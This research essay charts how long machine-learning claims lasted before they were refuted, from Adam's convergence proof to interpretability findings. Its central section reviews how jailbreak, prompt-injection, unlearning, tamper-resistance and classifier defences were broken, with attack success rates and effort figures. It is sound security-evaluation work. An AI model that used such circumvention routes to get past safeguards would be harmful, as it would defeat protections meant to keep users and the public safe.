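This refutation was public as a submission to ICLR 2018 long before its arXiv preprint was posted in April 2019. Dating it from the preprint gives a lag of more than four years, which is too long. ICLR hosted submissions on OpenReview, with discussions that anyone could read. According to ICLR's calendar, the submission deadline was 27 October 2017 and authors heard the decisions on 29 January 2018. A blog post, *Optimization for Deep Learning Highlights in 2017* (2017), described the counterexample while the paper was still a submission, so the paper probably became public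 between those two dates.

Other people had already found mistakes in the proof. *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer* (Bock, Goppold and Weiß, 2018) reports that Bock and Goppold found them independently in 2017 while writing their master's theses. One thesis was about server faults and the other about measuring the rotation of components, so someone looking for criticism of Adam would probably not have opened either. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (Akrout and Tweed, 2021) credits a third master's thesis, written at Oxford in the same year. Several people seem to have found the problem at about the same time, after more than two years without a known objection.

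The theses show that the mistake was found no later than 2017, but a mistake in a proof does not refute the theorem, which may still be true. Bock and colleagues were still trying to prove the theorem in April 2018. They repaired most of the proof but left one lemma as a conjecture, apparently unaware of the counterexample, which they do not cite. In November 2021 Akrout and Tweed showed that the lemma was also false, using a sequence of gradients that starts at 1 and shrinks as 1/√t. If the lemma was in the first version of the Adam paper, it had gone unrefuted for almost seven years.

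Kingma and Ba last revised their preprint on 30 January 2017, before the ICLR submission, so it contains no reply to the counterexample.

Adam remained useful in practice. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which scales steps using the largest running average of squared gradients so far, so the effective step never grows. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) write in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that people still seem to use Adam more than AMSGrad. BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with Adam or a close variant, using settings for which the 2017 counterexamples exist.

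Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why this need not cause trouble. Reddi and colleagues fixed the settings and then looked for a problem on which Adam fails, whereas somebody training a model has one problem and can adjust the settings to suit it. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₁ is below √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. It reaches either a point where the overall gradient is zero or the neighbourhood of one, depending on how much the gradients differ between batches of data. This guarantee is weaker than the 2014 one, since a point with zero gradient need not be the best point. They published a first version of the result in 2022.

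In July 2026 Heilman and Mohanty proved that every fixed pair of Adam's settings fails on some problem, including pairs with β₁ above √β₂, which the earlier counterexamples had not covered. This doesn't contradict the convergence result, because they too choose the problem after the settings. They also point out gaps in an example that Zhang and colleagues had used four months earlier to show that Adam can diverge. Its functions are mostly discontinuous, and the proof does not seem to cover all the settings. The error was small, since Heilman and Mohanty suggest a replacement that should give the same result, but it shows that specialists working on the same question can spot a mathematical slip within months.

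### The formula for best-of-n sampling

The distance in the 2020 formula for best-of-n sampling, introduced earlier, is a KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected answers have become. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI stated that it equals

log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved this with a model that has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Picking the best of many samples raises the probability of the good answer from one half to almost one, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases.

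They also proved that the formula never gives too small a value, and they put a limit on the error. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most

2n(n − 1)δ

Suppose a model writes long answers and none of them has a probability above one in a billion. With n = 1,000, the formula gives about 5.9 and is wrong by at most 0.002. It works here because the model is very unlikely to write the same answer twice. It can fail badly for short or predictable answers, such as yes or no.

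The equation is false as stated, so a coder should record a refutation, but later work has only qualified its use as an approximation. The damage to later papers is therefore hard to judge. Beirami and colleagues cite six papers that use the formula, and those that sampled long, varied text may be almost unaffected. Schaeffer and colleagues call the formula a loose upper bound, which is true of the two-answer model but too harsh for many practical uses.

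The counterexample took three to four years to appear, although it needs only a few lines of algebra and no computing. A short refutation can be hard to find, but here the simplest possible test case is enough. The most likely explanation for the delay is that people copied the formula from earlier papers without checking it.

### Weak comparisons

Many papers claim that a new method beats an older one, and the claim fails if the comparison was unfair or too noisy. In deep reinforcement learning, two training runs of the same method can end with very different scores. If two methods are equally good, their scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a researcher runs each method five times, the two averages will differ by 10 points or more about 43% of the time. With a hundred runs of each, a gap that large would almost never occur.

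*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, re-evaluated papers that made claims of this kind. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, it concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. The six-year lag in the table is for the oldest of these papers and is a poor guide to the typical lag. The methods still worked, and some may have been real improvements, but their ranking and some of the field's apparent progress did not hold up.

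Agarwal and colleagues thank the authors who supplied individual runs from their papers. Sharing the runs was more useful than a rebuttal, because a published average hides the variation between runs. The original authors had some of the evidence needed for a better comparison all along.

In 2025 Chandak and colleagues made a related complaint about papers on reinforcement learning for language models. These papers report how much a model improves with training, so an unfairly low score for the untrained model exaggerates the improvement, though the model may still have improved. The Sophia comparison had a similar fault because the competing method was badly tuned.

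A claim about privacy was challenged more quickly. At ICML 2022, Dong and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for claiming that data condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one, could produce models that were both accurate and private. It seems plausible that condensation would lose details about individual people. Carlini and colleagues replied the same year. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, statistical tests showed that condensation gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and a standard method was better than condensation. The theoretical argument also failed because one of its assumptions was stronger than its conclusion.

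The claim in the title, "Privacy for Free", was refuted in less than a year, though none of this counts against condensation as a way to make a data set smaller. The prize may have sped up the refutation by drawing attention to the paper, and the critics already had tests for leaks of private data.

### Assumptions built into the experiment

A repeatable experiment can still mislead if the researchers built the result into it. In 2018 Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that artificial neural networks had learned path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. Some units in the networks resembled grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations. Two NeurIPS papers, from 2019 and 2021, made similar claims. All three papers suggested that learning path integration naturally leads a network to the brain's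 solution.

In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and other researchers argued that the task had not produced the patterns. According to the position paper, of which he is also first author, the original researchers had inserted them through subtle choices in the networks' design. His group later added that these choices conflicted with known properties of the brain circuits. The networks did contain the patterns, so a team that reran the code would have confirmed the measurement and missed the problem. To test the explanation, somebody had to change the design choices and see whether the patterns disappeared.

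One critique came three to five years after the *Nature* paper, two to four years after the first NeurIPS paper, and less than two years after the second.

The dispute over model collapse, described earlier, also depended on an assumption, but the papers stated it. Shumailov and colleagues, in the *Nature* paper, and the other groups that found collapse discarded the real data after each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and others kept it in the mixture and saw little or no collapse.

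The earliest paper that Schaeffer and colleagues list is from 2023, so the qualification took less than two years. The disputed assumption was easy to find and change, which probably helped. No experiment on small models can determine whether the broader forecast was wrong, because that depends on how much real data developers keep.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not record a reply from the original authors in the privacy, grid-cell or model-collapse cases.

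### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in language models, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. This suggested that nobody could predict a larger model's abilities from smaller ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way the tasks were scored.

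A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and it scores a point only if all ten are right. Its expected score is p¹⁰, assuming that the parts are independent:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

Scoring only whole answers makes an ability seem almost absent until it suddenly appears, even though accuracy on each part has been rising steadily. Giving partial credit would show the improvement much earlier.

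The criticism qualifies the original claim, since the critics did not need to dispute the scores. It weakens the idea that something changes abruptly inside the model, but a steep rise in correct answers still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. One smooth measure also does not prove that every ability develops smoothly.

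## How long safety defences lasted before they were circumvented

Most safety defences with well-documented failures lasted from a few months to about two years before somebody published a successful attack. Attacking them often took only hours or days of work. These cases were chosen mostly because the defence failed, so they can't show what share of all defences fail.

They also come largely from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote almost every critique of an image defence described below, and several of those on language models. Carlini (2024) reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that he has broken over 30 published defences. The lags therefore depend partly on when a few people had time to examine each defence.

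### Image classifiers

The best-dated cases are defences for image classifiers, most of them now several years old.

| Defence | First public version | Published attack | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 months |
| Seven defences at ICLR 2018 | October 2017 or earlier | February 2018 | 3 months or more |
| Thirteen conference defences | 2018 to 2020 | February 2020 | up to about 2 years |
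| Honeypots, baseline version | April 2019 | September 2020 | 17 months |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | August 2024 | November 2024 | 3 months |

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of its creators' attack to 0.45%, but Carlini and Wagner's modified version of that attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against distilled networks. The modified attack worked on 86% of pictures against an ordinary network, though they warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had designed the changes for distilled networks.

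In February 2018, days after ICLR announced its decisions, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published attacks on defences accepted for that year's conference. They examined nine, excluding those with a mathematical proof, and circumvented six completely and one partly. Carlini (2020) recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the vast majority had not made classifiers more robust, but had only made successful attacks harder to find by the usual methods. The lag was about three months from the submission deadline, or longer for any paper already online by then.

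*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, which came from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Carlini had expected to find that defences had undeniably improved. By 2020, nearly all authors ran adaptive evaluations, which are tests designed with knowledge of how the defence works, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Ten of the thirteen papers included such a test, but the attacks they used were too weak.

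Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one they chose, so they did not leave out any that held up. If the sample had been random, thirteen failures out of thirteen would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defences could be circumvented. It was not random, so 79% is only a rough guide. The individual results are solid, though, because the developers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

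Of the thirteen defences, one was published in 2018, seven in 2019 and five in 2020. The papers on the 2020 defences had not yet been presented when the attacks appeared.

The attacks took little work compared with these lags. Carlini says he and three colleagues spent two months on the thirteen defences. Even if all four worked on nothing else, that is about thirteen person-days per defence, including the time spent writing the paper.

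An exact time is available for one other defence, the honeypot defence, which Shan and colleagues first posted in April 2019 and which is meant to detect altered pictures. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced its detection score from a reported minimum of 0.97 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. He recorded his screen throughout, and two and a half hours passed between his first look at the code and the final result. He says the attacks on the thirteen defences took about as long.

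The calendar lag of 17 months is more than 12,000 hours, about five thousand times the effort lag of two and a half hours. The calendar lag is therefore very weak evidence of the defence's strength. It was mostly the wait for somebody with the right skills to open the code, which the defence's authors had given Carlini early. The effort lag also needs careful interpretation, because Carlini had years of practice. The defence's authors had tried an attack of the same general form and failed, and Carlini could not explain why his version worked.

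Carlini tested only the baseline version of the defence. Shan and colleagues changed the defence before publishing it at a security conference. Under the coding rule given earlier, the amended version is a new claim with its own start date.

Carlini broke three successive versions of a defence accepted for the IEEE S&P security conference in 2024, and each attack required changing one line of code. When he told the authors about a bug that invalidated their tests, they added a component that was not in the paper, and he broke that version too. He then waited six weeks for details of another fix before publishing his account on 6 May. The new code arrived in late May, and he circumvented it the same day.

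Readers could have spotted the problem without running anything. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits under changes large enough to turn any picture into the same grey square. A classifier can only guess which of the ten digits a grey square used to be, so its accuracy under such changes can't exceed 10%.

### Image defences that held up

Adversarial training has lasted much longer. It trains a classifier on pictures altered to exploit its current weaknesses, and generates new ones as training continues. Athalye and colleagues did not circumvent two of the ICLR 2018 defences they examined, and both used adversarial training. The best-known version, by Madry and colleagues, dates from June 2017. Their public classifier for a standard set of small colour photographs originally kept about 47% accuracy under attack. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 44% with a stronger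 set of attacks.

A loss of three percentage points in almost three years is very small by the standards of this field. Tramèr and colleagues reduced most of the thirteen defences they tested to the accuracy of a baseline model. They also found that several defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. But the original claim was modest, since a classifier that is wrong more than half the time under attack is not secure, even if its weakness was measured accurately.

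Certified defences come with a proof, sometimes a statistical one, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes up to a small fixed size. If the proof and the code are correct, no future attack within that limit can lower the accuracy below the certified figure. The proof does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as rotating the picture.

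These successes cover the narrow problem of protecting against small changes to pictures. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe that problem as still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

### Twelve language-model defences

Defences for language models mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. A defended model should treat the material as information and ignore the instructions.

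*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

| Defence | First public version | Lag to October 2025 | Attack success in the retest |
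|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | January 2024 | 21 months | 98% |
| StruQ | February 2024 | 20 months | 100% |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | 19 months | above 95% |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | 16 months | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 2024 | 10 to 21 months | above 95% |
| Protect AI Detector | 2024 | 10 to 21 months | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | May 2025 | 5 months | above 90% |
| Meta SecAlign | July 2025 | 3 months | 96% |
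| PIGuard | 2025 | up to 9 months | 71% |
| Model Armor | 2025 | up to 9 months | above 90% |
| Data Sentinel | 2025 | up to 9 months | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | 2025 | up to 9 months | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The lags count calendar months, so each can be wrong by up to a month. For six of the defences, the table uses the year of the version that Nasr and colleagues cite, and an earlier release would make the lag longer. With these ranges, the median lag of the twelve defences is between 7½ and 12½ months. This median is not an estimate for language-model defences in general, because Nasr and colleagues picked well-known recent defences to cover a range of techniques, and a defence from 2025 could not have lasted more than nine months before the retest.

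The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test where they could, and the tests differ. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time.

For some defences, as with defensive distillation, the original measurement was sound and only the conclusion was wrong. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) reported that spotlighting reduced attack success from above 50% to below 2%, and called it a robust defence. Nasr and colleagues also measured an attack success rate as low as 1% with a fixed set of existing attacks, and the rate rose above 95% only when the attacks could adapt.

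Other claims were more cautious. *StruQ* (2024) claimed only that its system "significantly improves resistance to prompt injection attacks" compared with an unprotected model. Refuting this requires showing that the improvement disappears. An attack success rate of 100% shows this for the attack tested, though StruQ may still stop weaker ones. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), which introduced RPO, described the method as robust to a wide range of attacks, including unseen ones, but warned that it usually falls short of full robustness and that stronger attacks might break it. The retest refutes the broad claim of robustness and confirms the warning.

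### Why the October 2025 lags are upper limits

All twelve lags end in the same month because their end dates all come from a single batch re-evaluation, so the true dates are interval-censored. For at least two of the twelve, evidence was public earlier.

*Circuit breakers* are a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* presented the method in June 2024. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* reported 100% attack success against two protected models, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% in the original evaluation. The lag was one month, compared with sixteen in the table. However, the attack needed direct access to the model's internals. Schwinn and Geisler call this unrealistically strong for testing a company's private model,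 though it is relevant to models that anyone can download.

In August, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported a test closer to ordinary use, in which hired, experienced testers could only chat with the models. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests against Cygnet, a closed model from the circuit-breaker researchers. The original paper had reported a 0% success rate for every attack tested. For a claim about ordinary users, the time to refutation was therefore about two months.

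For Spotlighting, the earlier evidence was weaker. In May 2025, 14 months after the first version of the Spotlighting paper, a Google report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), used the company's own experiments to describe conditions under which the method would probably not work well. The report only qualified the claim, so the date of the full refutation is still October 2025, unless an earlier critique turns up.

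Li and colleagues also recorded how long successful attacks took. The averages for four defences ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, with 13.9 minutes for circuit breakers. These averages understate how long it would take to get through every harmful request, because they leave out failed attempts and each tester had at most 30 minutes. Defences that stopped more attacks did not consistently make the successful ones slower.

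### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. This approach is called machine unlearning, and its leading method, RMU, dates from March 2024.

Li and colleagues' testers recovered some of the removed knowledge by chatting with an RMU model. This experiment took them 240 hours and was harder than the others, perhaps because they had no technical training in biosecurity. In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered almost all of the knowledge (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*). The original model had answered 64.4% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. RMU cut this to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the most successful attack raised it to 64.7%.

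The September lag is six months, but the attackers in that test had full access to the model. RMU's creators had claimed protection only against people using the model from outside, and had reported that further training could undo it. The August result is therefore the better stop date for their claim, although it shows only that the protection is incomplete. Łucki and colleagues' results are better evidence against the wider idea that unlearning erases knowledge, and they conclude that it mostly hides the knowledge instead.

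Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model's safeguards survive that retraining. *Representation Noising* (May 2024) introduced RepNoise and reported that it gave significant resistance to all the attacks tested. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) introduced TAR, described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous tests its authors had considered, and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

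In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, seven months after RepNoise appeared and four months after TAR. They considered only the kinds of attacker that the original papers had covered. For RepNoise, they used the original model, code, data and settings. The original test had no randomness, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues varied the order of the training examples, ran the test five times, and found that this change alone could make the defence fail. RepNoise's developers could have discovered this by repeating their own experiment with the examples in a different order.

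The critics tested a second version of TAR at its authors' request. The TAR paper thanks five of the ten critics for useful discussions, without specifying the topics. TAR's authors may therefore have heard about some of the problems before December.

More recent tests support these findings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, including TAR and circuit breakers. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while leaving most of the model's general ability intact. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simple attacks raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. At the low end of that range, the defence still stopped most attempts.

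### Bounties for breaking constitutional classifiers

Public bounties are one of the few sources of data on how much effort people spend on failed attempts to circumvent a defence. Anthropic has run several on its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. The company trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block.

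*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) reports on a bounty to which the researchers invited 405 people. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak. One report looked like a success but relied on a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the system.

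Only universal jailbreaks were counted because someone without expertise who wants to carry out a complicated process needs reliable and detailed help at almost every step. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is therefore much less dangerous than a universal one.

The result applied to a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues tested a more usable version only with automated attacks. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the unprotected model.

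Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave figures for four later systems in January 2026:

| System | Amount of testing | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 queries | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 1 | 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 0 | 33 hours on average for less complete jailbreaks |
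| Final production version | more than 1,700 hours | 0 | none found |

The times are not strictly comparable. The 100-hour figure comes from a single case, and the 33-hour figure is for attacks that got answers to most of the questions, but not full detail on all of them. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version with substantial effort and automated tools, so a zero in the table does not mean a system is unbreakable.

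The average of 27 hours also leaves out everybody who tried and failed, so it understates the effort that a typical tester would need.

The 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak set a rough limit on how easy the final system is to break. If every hour had the same small chance of success, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, and a determined group could spend that long. The assumption is crude, since an expert is more likely to succeed in a given hour than a beginner.

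Everyone who wrote the two papers reporting these figures worked at Anthropic or had collaborated with it on the system. The testers had money at stake and no reason to go easy on the system, but Anthropic set the questions and defined success. The results are stronger evidence than most defences have when they are published, but they are not independent confirmation.

### Defences that only raise the cost

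Defenders can reply that a breakable safeguard can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare safeguards to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. If a burglar with better tools opens the safe in an hour, that does not refute the rating.

A claim about how much effort it takes to circumvent a defence is weaker than a claim that the defence is robust. To refute it, a critic needs more than one successful attack and has to show that the attack takes less effort than the defender claimed. Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard will hold for 100 hours against a skilled person who can only chat with the model. A success after 150 hours is consistent with the claim, while a method that reliably works within 20 hours refutes it. A success after 20 hours by somebody who has downloaded the model's weights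 is irrelevant to the claim.

Many of the refutations described above would not count against a claim of this kind. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have a lot of computing power, and they did not measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results refute the claims of robustness but do not show whether the defences make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which block unsophisticated attacks have some practical value, but not that a system is secure because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors.

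Some evidence suggests that attackers with more resources circumvent defences more often. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested ten prompt-injection defences in June 2026 with a small budget and no inside knowledge. PIGuard, which had blocked every attack in a fixed set when protecting one particular model, let through 28% of the new attacks. Nasr and colleagues, with more resources, had reached a 71% success rate against the same defence. The two teams used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Ma and colleagues also found that some defences still protected the model, especially those that restrict which actions it can take.

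A claim that a defence raises the cost of an attack can also be wrong, or it can be true but matter little. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of tamper-resistant training which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps. When other teams test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand several hundred. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $10. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $10 makes it ten times as expensive but doesn't deter a serious attacker. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how these costs change for larger models.

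To code such a claim, a researcher has to record what access the attacker had, how much time or money the attack used, and what counted as success. The date also matters, because computing gets cheaper and attacks improve, so a claim that was true in 2024 may be false by 2026. If the claim was only about what an attack would cost at the time, a cheaper attack in 2026 does not refute it.

### When an attack on a language model counts as a success

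An attack on an image classifier has worked if the classifier gives the wrong label and the change to the picture is within an agreed limit, which is usually easy to check. Rando and colleagues argue that neither part of this test carries over well to language models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker may write any prompt, so there is no agreed limit on what counts as a fair attack. For example, someone who gets a model to repeat a harmful passage learns nothing that was not in their own request.

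To score thousands of answers, researchers often use another language model as a judge. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless or useless. Judges can also be fooled into recording a successful attack as a failure. If a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, the defence may look nearly perfect because both miss the same harmful answers. These errors can lead researchers to report a false refutation or miss a real one.

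Even a correctly scored attack may be impossible to check later. Companies update their models without announcing it and often patch a weakness soon after someone reports it. A second team that can't repeat the attack doesn't know whether the first result was wrong or the system has changed.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the argument that jailbreaks should be an easier problem than altered pictures, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier has to keep recognising cats. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of innocent-looking questions, so it is still hard to tell whether a model will never reveal it. They recommend that researchers who want to measure scientific progress work on narrower, exactly defined problems. For real-world security, they accept that showing an attack can be valuable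 even when nobody can say precisely how harmful the result is.

How long a defence lasted can depend entirely on how circumvention is defined. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty extracted some harmful information, but none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. When the paper came out, the claim that no participant had found a universal jailbreak was still true, but a claim that the system never gives harmful answers would already have been false.

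## How long interpretability findings took to be revised

Interpretability claims have stood for five months to about four years before someone publicly revised them. Revisions usually qualified the claims, and most of the original measurements held up. As with the earlier cases, these lags show a range, not an average.

Some interpretability claims are about methods, for example that saliency maps reveal what networks are doing. Others are about models, for example that a particular network stores facts in its middle layers. One test on one network can be enough to expose a faulty method, and the fault then casts doubt on every finding that relied on it. Even a correct finding about one network may not apply to another.

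### Guided backpropagation

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much a classifier's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy. In December 2014, *Striving for Simplicity* introduced guided backpropagation, which works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation but discards negative values on the way. The pictures were cleaner than those from an earlier technique, and the paper presented them as a way to visualize what a network's higher layers have learned.

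In October 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published the random-weights test described earlier, which guided backpropagation failed. Measured to that date, the lag is three years and ten months. It is shorter if measured to the group's earlier ICLR workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported a similar result. The arXiv copy of that paper is also from October, but a reply to it, *A Note about* (2018), appeared in June, so the workshop paper was available by then.

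In May 2018, Nie, Zhang and colleagues had argued mathematically, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, whatever the network decides. The lag is therefore no more than three years and five months. They started from a known oddity, which was that guided maps looked more meaningful to people than plain gradients but depended less on the class they were supposed to explain.

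The random-weights test needs no training, so someone could have run it in December 2014. Adebayo and colleagues write that visual appeal had often guided how researchers developed these methods, which may explain why the test came so late.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the refutation three years later. In an ordinary photograph, the object that the classifier has to recognise may also have the strongest outlines, so a correct map can look like the output of an edge detector. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked different from those of a random network.

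Plain gradients also passed the new test, and the paper found no reason in these results to prefer either method. A coder should record a refutation in 2018 and a partial rebuttal in October 2021. Guided backpropagation can reveal something about what a network has learned, but a convincing map of a single object is poor evidence that the method has done so. Nobody knows what the correct map for a real photograph looks like, so neither test measures how accurate the maps are.

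### Attention weights

Many language networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word in a text a weight and takes a weighted average of the words' internal representations. Because the weights add up to one, they can look like a measure of each word's importance to the network's answer.

In February 2019, Jain and Wallace tested this on a variety of language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often did not correlate with importance as measured by gradients, and that very different sets of weights led to the same predictions. This can happen when several words have similar representations. If "superb" and "excellent" have nearly the same representation, moving most of the weight from the first to the second barely changes the weighted average.

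The claim is hard to date because Jain and Wallace describe it as one that people often make at least implicitly, and they don't trace it to a first statement. Attention became popular after a 2014 paper on machine translation, so the lag is at most about four and a half years.

The reply took six months. In August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that the result depends on what one means by an explanation and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests:

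- comparing the model with one that gives every word the same weight;
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed;
- freezing the weights and using them in a separate diagnostic model;
- training a complete model to have different weights while making the same predictions.

The last test addresses the objection, also mentioned in *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), that changing attention weights without retraining the rest of the model can bias the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter found alternative weights that were reliable in this sense, but those weights performed poorly in the diagnostic model. This suggests that the original weights carried information that the alternatives lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded only that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation.

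In January 2022, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu) reported experiments on whether attention helped people to trust and rely on a model appropriately. Akula and Zhu considered only tasks where attention agrees with gradient-based importance, and concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. In September 2023, *Explainability for Large Language Models* described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

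These results can all be correct, because agreement with gradients, uniqueness and usefulness to people are different properties. The claim that attention weights automatically show which inputs mattered has not held up. Whether they do in a particular model depends on the test. The dispute would have been shorter if researchers had chosen a definition first.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

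Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find cleaner units, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations (the numbers passing through one of its layers). The copy has to pass through a layer in which only a few units are active at a time. If x is the list of activations for one word, the autoencoder approximates it as

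x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. b is the same for every word. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes feature activity, so most fᵢ(x) are zero.

In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that the features found by sparse autoencoders scored higher for interpretability than the baselines it tested. In October, Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of a one-layer model. They extracted 4,096 features from its 512 neurons. One feature responded to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew text. A member of the team scored samples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

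A feature can be interpretable because of patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked for this at the start by shuffling the model's weights and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to a single word or symbol, such as "file" or "nature", and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

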